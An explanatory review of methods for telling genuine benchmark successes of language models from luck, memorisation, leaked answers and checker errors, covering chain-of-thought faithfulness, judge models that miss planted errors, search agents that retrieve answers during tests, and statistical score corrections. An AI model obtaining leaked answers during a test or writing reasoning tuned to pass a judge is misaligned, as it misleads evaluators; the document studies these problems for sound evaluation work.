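A model's chain of thought may not describe the computation that led to its answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models' explanations of how they added numbers did not match their internal computations.

A mismatch between a model's written reasoning and how it actually reached its answer matters less when the written reasoning is sound than when it is flawed. A model that is guessing is very unlikely to write a complete, valid derivation, so such a derivation is evidence against guessing even if the model reached the answer another way. But a model may reach an answer by a reliable internal process and then explain it badly, and a reader who relies on the text would wrongly count that success as a guess.

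Bachmann and colleagues directly test the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer. They cut off a chain of thought partway through, let the model continue it 128 times, and record how often it reaches the right answer, which they call the potential of the partial chain. If the potential jumps from 3% to 60% after a certain step, the model had been struggling with that step. If a model has narrowed the answer down to 50 candidates and picks one at random, the potential stays near 2% until the model writes its choice.

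A jump at the very end is called a late spike. The team looked for late spikes in right answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), leaving out problems that a model always solved:

| Model | Right answers with a late spike |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% |

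In the examples the team read, late spikes very often coincided with guessing, and some models even wrote that they were guessing. Both Qwen2.5 models had a much lower pass@k on the 2025 examination once the team discounted the flagged attempts.

A late spike doesn't prove that the model guessed, because the last step may be the hardest. The method can also miss guesses. If a model settles on an answer in its first line and then writes a justification, the potential jumps at once and stays high. An evaluator would still have to read the text before the jump to see whether it gives a reason for the answer. The method takes a lot of compute too, since testing 20 points in a single chain requires 2,560 continuations.

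### Reading the successes by hand

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether base models that solve more problems at large k are reasoning or guessing. Before reading any chains of thought for AIME 2024, they removed the problems that were easy to guess. To find these, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem repeatedly without a chain of thought. They classed a problem as guessable if the model was occasionally right, but less than about 5% of the time. They kept problems that the model often got right this way, because those were probably easy to solve. The filter reduced the test from 30 problems to 18.

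This no-reasoning filter takes little compute, but it misses guesses that a model makes after ruling out most of the possible answers in its chain of thought. It also keeps any problem whose answer the model remembers reliably, and any problem with ten equally plausible answers, since guessing among them succeeds 10% of the time, which is above the cut-off. The filter needs many direct answers per problem to catch problems whose answers the model only rarely guesses.

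The team then gave the 18 problems to the base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, this time with chains of thought. For each problem that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they read every successful chain. The base model had seven such problems. Five had at least one valid chain, one had none, and one was ambiguous because the model had skipped steps. The trained model had six such problems, and four had at least one valid chain.

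These samples are tiny. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 36% to 99.6% for five out of six, and 22% to 96% for four out of six. Both intervals include 50%, so it remains possible that most of the rarely solved problems of this kind were solved without a valid chain. The counts also differ by only one problem, which is no evidence that either model reasons better.

The same team read chains for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 25 problems that each model had solved less than 5% of the time. They found a valid chain for 24 of the base model's problems (interval 80% to 99.9%) and 23 of the trained model's (74% to 99%). These intervals are much narrower, but the problems are far easier.

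One valid chain is enough to show that a model can produce a sound solution to a problem. It doesn't show what share of the successes were sound, and a reader who searches many chains for a valid one has many chances to accept an invalid one by mistake. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts, all former contestants or national finalists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded more than 5,000 proofs written by models. When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which makes p about 5%. If a reader wrongly passes 5% of invalid chains, and a model has guessed the answer to one problem 20 times, the chance that at least one of those guesses passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

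Grading individual chains avoids this. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama 3 8B answer 128 GSM8K problems 10,000 times each. They then read 105 chains that had led to accepted answers, three per problem:

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chains read | Valid | Invalid | Matched a wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
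| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Over 90% of the chains were valid, but the rarest successes were less reliable. In the top row, 4 of the 15 accepted answers (27%) were spurious. Three of them came from a single problem with a wrong answer key, and matching a wrong key is not a genuine success. Of the other 12 chains, 11 were valid. The 15 chains come from only five problems, so another five problems could easily have given 0% or 50%.

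### Handing the reading to a judging model

People can't read tens of thousands of chains of thought, so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a model to judge them. Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if its final answer is right and the judging model approves its reasoning. If 4 of 100 attempts at an item have the right answer, and the judging model approves the reasoning in one of those four, the estimate of pass@10 is about 35%, but CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

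Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, which is disputed. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as k increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. They concluded that many of the base model's right answers came from flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

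The judging model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is small, so to limit its errors the team had it check every chain several times. They reported results under three rules for accepting a chain: at least one approval, a majority of approvals, or approval every time. They also checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, and they acknowledge that it approves some invalid chains and rejects some valid ones.

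#### Planting errors to test the judging model

In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judging models notice flawed reasoning under the metric's own procedure. They took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four damaged copies of each:

- one number in the middle of the chain replaced by a similar number, with the final answer still right
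- the last quarter of the chain deleted, with the right final answer added back
- only the final answer changed
- the final answer changed everywhere it appeared, so that the chain and the answer still agreed

Three judging models, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, assessed each version three times. These are the shares that they accepted by majority vote:

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The metric's original judge |
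|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no detectable difference to any of the three. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the same wrong number ran through all the reasoning, even though those solutions contained more errors. Their verdicts evidently depended more on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer than on whether the steps were right.

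CoT-Pass@k sends only attempts with right answers to the judging model, so the cases in the last two rows of the table never arise in normal use. Across the other three rows, each judging model's acceptance rate varies by at most 8 points. A metric that depends on these verdicts can't reliably remove right answers with damaged reasoning.

The planted errors differ from guesses. A solution with one altered digit still contains a sound method, and many readers would forgive the slip. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps. A solution that breaks off and announces an answer may be easier to spot, though deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points. Taşaltı and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to lucky guesses, because it used solutions with right answers and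 invalid reasoning. Leading judging models passed up to half of those solutions as flawless.

#### The shrinking gap to pass@k

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judging model changes the score. With 64 attempts per problem, they subtracted CoT-Pass@64 from pass@64 and averaged the difference over four tests. The gap was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models (95% interval 16.4 to 23.0) and 4.1 points for newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models (2.7 to 5.5).

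Qwen3.6, the main judging model in this comparison, approved about 62% of the older models' right answers and 95% of the newer models'. A problem keeps its credit if at least one right answer is approved, so the number of right answers also matters. If approvals were independent, a problem with one right answer from an older model would lose its credit 38% of the time, while one with ten would almost never lose it. The gap between the generations remained when the team compared problems with the same number of right answers, so that number doesn't explain the whole gap.

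The smaller gap could mean that the newer models reason better, or that they write reasoning that looks more convincing to a judging model. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the same judging model missed the planted errors. The newer models it covers are also all small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

For two of the newer models, allowing longer solutions raised pass@64 on AIME 2026 from 40% to about 97%, but the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at exactly zero. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judging model responds to planted errors, and report the score next to plain pass@k. An evaluator with only a few successes can simply have people read them all.

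#### What judging models miss

The errors that judging models overlook tend to sound reasonable. In *C2-Faith* (2026), Mittal and Arike planted faulty steps in mathematical solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini caught steps with concrete mathematical content, such as fractions and sums, more often than steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute".

Judging models also fill in gaps in a solver's reasoning. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a set of logic problems with a program that checks every step, a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was "operational" and had "dispensers". The problem included a rule linking these properties, but the model did not cite it. The program rejected the step, while the judging models accepted it. Whether the omission should count against the solver depends on what is being claimed about the solver, because a model may use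 a rule without citing it.

A detailed marking scheme helps only partly. The automatic grader ProofGrader, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), marked 10.8% of cases more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These errors nearly cancel in an average, but an evaluator with three successes to classify could still misclassify one because of them. Some of the overmarked proofs had the expected structure and vocabulary but depended on a false claim. ProofGrader is based on OpenAI's o3 and made errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions, a higher rate than on other models' solutions.

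### Grading the proof instead of the answer

An evaluator can also make the reasoning part of the task. If the model has to produce a proof, a valid proof is a success however the model found it, even if the text doesn't reflect the model's internal computation. A lucky final answer no longer earns credit on its own.

Scores can change a lot when the reasoning is graded as well as the final answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces IneqMath, a test that marks the final answer and then the individual steps. In *IMProofBench* (2025), people grade proofs for research-level problems, and 45 of the questions also have final answers that can be marked separately.

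| Test and model | Right final answer | Reasoning or proof also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| IneqMath, Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| IneqMath, o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| IneqMath, Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 | 75% | 49% |

The two IMProofBench figures may cover different sets of questions, so the 26-point difference is only approximate. Across the questions marked both ways, the correlation between final-answer scores and proof grades was 0.51.

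Dekoninck and colleagues found smaller differences on 112 competition problems with final answers. When they also required a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the test, so proof scores can't be estimated by applying a standard reduction to answer scores.

A low proof score is weak evidence that a model's right answers were luck, because proof grading tests a more demanding skill than answer grading. For many symmetric inequalities, a solver can find the best possible constant by setting all the variables equal. This doesn't prove that the constant works for other values, but it gives the right answer on many similar problems, so an attempt that fails as a proof may still be a genuine success. The IneqMath results therefore don't mean that Grok 3 mini guessed more than 90% of its right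 answers.

A program can check formal proofs, so no human or model has to judge the reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write such proofs in a simple logical language. On one of the harder tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, although o4-mini had slightly outscored o3 on AIME 2025, which grades only final answers. The two tests cover different material, so the reversal could have causes other than grading. Still, 6% on machine-checked proofs is much harder to attribute to lucky guesses than 6% on a multiple-choice test.

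#### Explanations for yes-or-no verdicts

Many tasks require only a verdict, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Random guessing gets about half of these right, so also requiring a correct reason can change the score a lot. For *Solver to System* (2026), an expert examined 20 cases in which models had correctly called a damaged scientific program invalid. In 4 of the 10 cases from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the expert found an incorrect claim in the justification. Such a claim doesn't always make the main reason wrong, and ten cases are too few for a useful estimate.

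*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows that the difference between scoring a model's verdict and scoring its reason depends on what the model can check. Judging models looked for faults in answers that cited technical documents, some of which newer documents had replaced. When Gemini had both the old and the new text, it caught 43 of 48 faults, whether the evaluators counted any objection or only the right one. In a pilot where Gemini had only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for just 11 (46%).

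## Leaked test items and answers

A model that has seen a test's answers can pass all the earlier checks. It scores above the guessing floor and can get the same items right on every attempt. If it has also seen a worked solution, it can write that out as its chain of thought. Evaluators therefore need separate tests for leakage, and which test to use depends on how the answers reached the model.

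### How items and answers leak

The best-known way for test items and answers to leak is through training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web together with their answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched for the items of six multiple-choice tests with search engines and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Leakage ranged from 1% to 47% across the tests. Models were generally much more accurate on the leaked items of two tests, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions, but leakage made little difference on MMLU. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the share of leaked items how many successes came from the leak.

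Training data can also contain near-copies, such as a reworded or translated item or a discussion of its solution. These can get past filters that look for matching text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, describes three such filters. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another compared sequences of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and dropped any document whose overlap with a test exceeded 40%. The third looked for canary strings, unusual character sequences that some test makers add to their files so that developers can exclude those files. Reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models still got through.

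An agent with web search can also find answers during the test, even if its training data contained none.

Finally, repeated scoring can leak information about items that no outsider has read. Suppose an evaluator keeps 100 five-option questions secret but reports the exact score of every list of answers that a competitor submits. The competitor can change one answer at a time and see how the score changes. After one initial submission, each question takes at most three more, so 301 submissions are enough to reveal the whole answer key.

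This trick hardly works on ARC-AGI-1, where each answer is a whole grid, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower leak. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks, and competitors saw an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that changed its program and saw the score rise learned a little about those tasks. Over thousands of scores, teams could end up tuning their programs to these 100 tasks instead of making them better at such puzzles in general.

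Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk but don't measure it. Their other figures allow a rough check, because the organisers added a second hidden set of 100 tasks in 2024. The 2020 winning program scored 20% on the old set and 17% on the new one, and the 2024 winner scored 53.5% and 56%. The standard errors of these differences are about 5 and 7 points, so the results show no clear sign of tuning but can't rule out an effect of several points, which could account for all of a low score.

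### Why a small leak matters most at low scores

Suppose a model remembers the answers to three of 100 items, and the leak is unrelated to which items the model can solve. If it can solve a share s of the items without help, its expected score is s + 0.03(1 − s):

| Items the model can solve | Expected score | Share of successes due to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |
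| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 0.3% |

The same leak that accounts for the whole of a 3% score is almost invisible at 90%. Even a very large leak can have little effect on a strong model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Gemini Deep Research, a Google agent that searches the web, on 100 questions from MedQA, a medical examination. For 60 of them, the agent opened a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak could have added only about two points. (The 97% may include answers that the model remembered from training.)

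Recall is also hard to tell from dependable skill. A model that always reproduces three memorized answers gets the same Pass@k and Cover@τ as one that can always solve three items, so consistent success rules out luck but not recall. Recall may also explain inconsistent success, because a model may reproduce a partly memorized answer in only a few percent of its attempts.

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows that it recalled an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the model's response to an AIME problem about the divisors of 2025, which asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model reached the fraction 27,903/32,768, then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation.

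It is plausible that the model remembered the answer, but it may instead have worked it out internally from an earlier line. That line had the correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. In the next step, the model wrongly subtracted 1 from the numerator. Testing the model on an altered version of the problem would help decide between these explanations.

### Completing a truncated question

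One way to find out whether a model has seen a test is to give it the beginning of each question and ask it to continue. A model that has never seen the question can rarely guess the exact wording of the rest.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that has been on the web for years. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original problem, about powers of 2, and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem. The team cut every problem after 60% of its text and counted how often each model reproduced the ending exactly:

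| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after both models, Qwen got 2% and Llama 1%. The contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen was trained on MATH-500 or close copies of it.

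A model can complete a problem it was never trained on if only a short piece is cut off. Given 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, although they were newer than the model. The missing text was short, and many AIME problems end in a stock phrase about finding m + n. An evaluator therefore needs a control, such as newer items or a model that could not have been trained on the test. Right answers to truncated problems also need a control, because Llama got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning, and one problem in 30 is a score of 3.3%.

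The truncation test misses a model that has memorized an answer but not the wording of the question, or that was trained on a reworded copy. Wu and colleagues also took only the model's most probable continuation, so they would have missed text that it reproduces only occasionally. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the item, but the model may also be able to solve the problem without recalling the answer.

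### New items and parallel tests

A model can't have trained on test items written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Evaluators can therefore compare its scores on items from before and after that date. Unsolved research problems give similar protection because they have no answers to leak.

A test that is too recent to be in one model's training data may be in a later model's. AIME 2025 was new to the Qwen2.5 models, but Anthropic suspects that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised its problem about the divisors of 2025. A stated cutoff may also cover only part of the training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's web data ends in May 2025, but its training also used data from other companies, contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself. The card gives no end date for these other sources.

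Comparing a model's scores on old and new items is a weak check for leaks when successes are rare. Suppose a test has 30 old and 30 new items of equal difficulty, and a model solves three, all of them old. If nothing had leaked, all three would still fall among the old items about 12% of the time. With five successes, the chance that all were on old items would be about 3%. The comparison can also mislead because new items may be harder than old ones, or may resemble them so closely that the model has in effect seen them.

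A parallel test avoids some of these problems because its writers match new items to the old test in style and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k (2024), for which Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. A parallel test estimates how much leakage inflates the average score, but it can't show which correct answers came from leakage. Any mismatch in difficulty also distorts the estimate.

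Computer-generated items give an unlimited supply of new questions. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, which combines random numbers, fractions and powers into calculations of 1 to 20 steps. They used it to study why reinforcement learning with random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are right. On the new calculations, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The truncation results support that reading, but RandomCalculation isn't a close match for MATH-500, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition problems.

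### Changing the numbers or the wording

An evaluator with only three successes can test each one by altering the item and running it again. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so a remembered answer becomes wrong. Huang and colleagues used this method to show that MetaMath-13B depended on its training problems.

This approach suits low scores because each item serves as its own comparison. If a model passes the original in 20 of 20 attempts and the altered version in none, that one item is strong evidence of a leak, whereas a date split needs several successes. The evaluator should also rerun the original, because a lucky success will usually fail to repeat on either version. A model that gives the old answer to the new question has probably either recalled the old item or failed to notice the change.

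Changing only the wording is a weaker test, because the answer stays the same and a model may still recognise the item. Reordering the options has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues report that search agents that had found a leaked answer sometimes chose the wrong option at first, because the website listed the options in a different order, but often corrected themselves a step or two later.

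The main difficulty with altering an item is that the new version may be harder. Larger numbers can turn an easy sum into a long one, and a new condition may require a new idea. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions to people, or to a model that can't have seen the original. If they also do worse on the altered version, the tested model's drop in score isn't all due to recall.

Altered items can also be easier than the originals. *Section 6*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check on CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training data, but all the models scored higher on altered versions. This suggests that memorisation had little effect, though the altered versions could have hidden a real effect if they were easier. According to the notes,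 Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about leakage.

### Reproducing a known error in the answer key

Some answer keys contain mistakes. A model that solves such an item correctly gets no credit, so an answer that matches the mistaken key is a sign that the model memorized it.

Suppose 20 items have wrong answers in the key, and a model that has never seen the key would match each one by accident 1% of the time. Three or more matches would then occur in only about one test in 1,000. But the 1% may be too low, because key errors often come from a natural slip that a model can make too. Brown and colleagues found a wrong answer in the GSM8K key, and Llama 3 8B matched it in fewer than 10% of its attempts. An ordinary mistake explains those matches at least as well as recall does.

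An evaluator can estimate the accident rate from models older than the test. The method still needs a test with several known errors, and it misses models that learned from a corrected key or a correct solution elsewhere.

### Private test sets

Keeping the items secret prevents most leakage through training data. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The organisers use the semi-private set for scores during a competition and for testing commercial models. Testing such a model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the organisers accept some risk of a leak. They reserve the private set for final scores.

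This arrangement also limits how much competitors can learn from repeated scoring. That limit matters because the 2025 competition alone drew 15,154 entries, more than the estimated number of scores that leaked from ARC-AGI-1 over its four competitions.

A higher score on public tasks than on hidden ones suggests leakage only if the two sets are equally hard. On ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so a lower private score was weak evidence of leakage. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers matched the sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, but sets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. Keeping tasks hidden also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, and it gives less protection if the hidden tasks closely resemble public ones.

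### Answers found during the test

An agent with web search can still look up the answer. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination, a term they credit to Han and colleagues (2025). They ran Tongyi Deep Research on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, recorded every search result and page, and checked these for benchmark sites' URLs and text that matched the question. They used a model to judge whether a page gave the answer.

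| What the agent retrieved | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the benchmark | 77 | 16 (21%) |
| Only links that pointed to a benchmark | 66 | 18 (27%) |
| The question or its source, without the answer | 3 | 0 |
| The question with its answer | 3 | 3 (100%) |

Web search raised the agent's score from 15.4% to 24.8%. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, which matches the difference between 24.8% and the 20.8% in the top row. That estimate seems too high, because a link to a benchmark site doesn't give the agent an answer, and on two of the six tests in the study the agent did worse on the questions for which such links appeared.

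The three answers the agent found are worth at most 2 points. The detector may have missed a few more, since it caught only 83.3% of the leaks people identified on another test. Two points is a small part of a 24.8% score, but it would be the entire score of an agent that couldn't solve any of the questions.

Older tests leak far more. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it opened such a page and 79% of the time at the next step. Part of this rise comes from the scoring, which counted a step as wrong if the agent hadn't yet given an answer.

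Developers have found the same problem in their own tests. In March 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. An improved detection system had flagged 11 "unintended solutions" from a version that used several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight of the 11 answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a similar correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11 flagged problems right on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

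These reruns show that a model that found a leaked answer might have succeeded without it, so counting every flagged success as a failure can overcorrect. Anthropic counted three further solutions by the single-agent version of Opus 4.6 as failures, which lowered its score by 0.24 points. At that rate, counting 11 leaked answers as failures would lower a score by about 0.9 points.

Reading the agent's search log is the most direct way to find such cases, but the result depends on what the evaluator looks for. *Agent2World* (2025), which tests agents that write formal models of an environment, reports that no ten-token sequence appeared in both the retrieved pages and the reference solutions on any of its three tests. That makes direct copying unlikely, but the check can't detect a solution that a website explained in other words.

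Blocking known websites prevents only the leaks that someone has already found. A stronger remedy is to restrict the agent to a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus does this with about 100,000 human-checked web pages, so every agent also searches the same sources. Answers that a model learned in training remain a problem.

### Familiarity and legitimate learning

Distinguishing a remembered method from a remembered answer usually answers the objection that everyone learns through exposure, but a model can remember both. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but its results on the newly generated calculations still suggested that it was better at mathematics than Llama 3.1.

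Familiarity with a format is harder to classify. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a hidden ARC task. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and argue that models can now overfit even a hidden test if its tasks are too similar to public ones.

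Nothing in this example suggests that Gemini had seen the hidden tasks themselves. Chollet and colleagues can't determine whether the overfitting was intentional or how much it raised scores. They also regard the ability to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks as real progress.

Whether such familiarity should count against a score depends on the claim. Practice on public puzzles is legitimate if the claim is only that a model can solve coloured-grid puzzles, but it weakens the evidence for what ARC is meant to measure, which is how well a model handles tasks that nobody could prepare for. An evaluator could measure part of the effect by randomly choosing which number stands for each colour in a puzzle and keeping that assignment throughout the puzzle. This leaves the logic of most puzzles intact but removes any advantage from knowing the usual codes.

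Wang and colleagues count it as a form of leakage when an agent searching the web finds the article a question was made from. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. But finding the right article is a large part of a research agent's job. An agent that reads the article could also answer other questions about the same study, whereas a copied answer key would not help with those.

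## Checkers that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

A leaked answer is still a right answer, so even a perfect checker accepts it. Real checkers also pass some wrong solutions (false accepts) and fail some right ones (false rejects). What these errors look like depends on the checker:

| Checker | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer | The key is wrong and the model is right, or the program can't match a right answer written differently |
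| Unit tests | The tests miss a fault in the code | The tests require something that the task never asked for |
| Judging model | It approves a wrong or empty answer | It fails to recognise a right answer |
| Check of the state an agent leaves behind | The state is right although the agent never did the task | The agent did the task in a way that the check doesn't allow for |

### Correcting a score for checker errors

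The score identity predicts the score from a model's true success rate and the checker's error rates. An evaluator who knows the score and the error rates can run it backwards. Collecting the terms that contain s gives score = a + s(1 − r − a), so:

s = (score − a)/(1 − r − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from disease screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test missed 5.9% of infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people (3.1%). The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031)/(1 − 0.059 − 0.031) = 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true prevalence of zero. About four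 fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

To use the formula on an AI test, people mark a sample of the model's answers and compare their verdicts with the checker's. If they measure *a* on wrong answers only, the formula's result still includes lucky and leaked answers.

The formula fails when a checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, because 1 − r − a is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that as a checker nears this point, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

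#### A 1% success rate and a 2% false-accept rate

Suppose a model produces a genuine solution in 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts all of these along with 2% of everything else. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are genuine solutions. The checker also accepts 198 of the other 9,900, so the score is about 3% and only about a third of the accepted answers (34%) are genuine. The general formula is:

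share of successes that are genuine = s(1 − r)/[s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a]

In medicine this share is called the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the same checker graded a stronger model that solved half the items, 98% of the accepted answers would be genuine. For the model with a 1% success rate, the false-accept rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 90% of the accepted answers to be genuine.

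#### When the false-accept rate is uncertain

Suppose an evaluator has run enough attempts that a score of 3% is practically exact. To estimate a, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, the evaluator gives it 100 answers known to be wrong, and it accepts two. If the checker never rejects right answers (r = 0), the corrected rate is (3% − 2%)/98%, or about 1%. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. If a is 0.24%, the model's true rate is 2.8%, and if a is 3% or more, the whole score could consist of false accepts.

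Even if the checker accepts none of the 100 wrong answers, the rule of three implies that its false-accept rate could still be as high as 3%, which is enough to explain the entire score.

The same problem caused a dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) came back positive. The test had given 2 false positives among 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%. Correcting for this and for infections the test missed gives an estimated prevalence of about 1.1%. But Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, points out that the confidence interval for the false-positive rate reaches 1.79%, and a rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives even if nobody were infected. He concludes that the Californian studies are consistent with any prevalence from 0% to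 2%. If the false-positive rate were close to 0.5%, the range would narrow to 0.7% to 1.5%.

A score below a gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, used a model to decide which pairs of review comments were similar. In a calibration sample, the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%. To compute the interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing both the papers and the calibration counts each time, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the error rates. If the model had wrongly matched none of the 94 pairs, though, every redrawn count of false matches would also have been zero, and the interval would have ignored the possibility that they could occur.

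Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that shows which errors are worth measuring. In the symbols used here, with n scored attempts, and with m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right answers marked by hand:

variance ≈ [score(1 − score)/n + (1 − s)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + s² × r(1 − r)/m₁]/(1 − r − a)²

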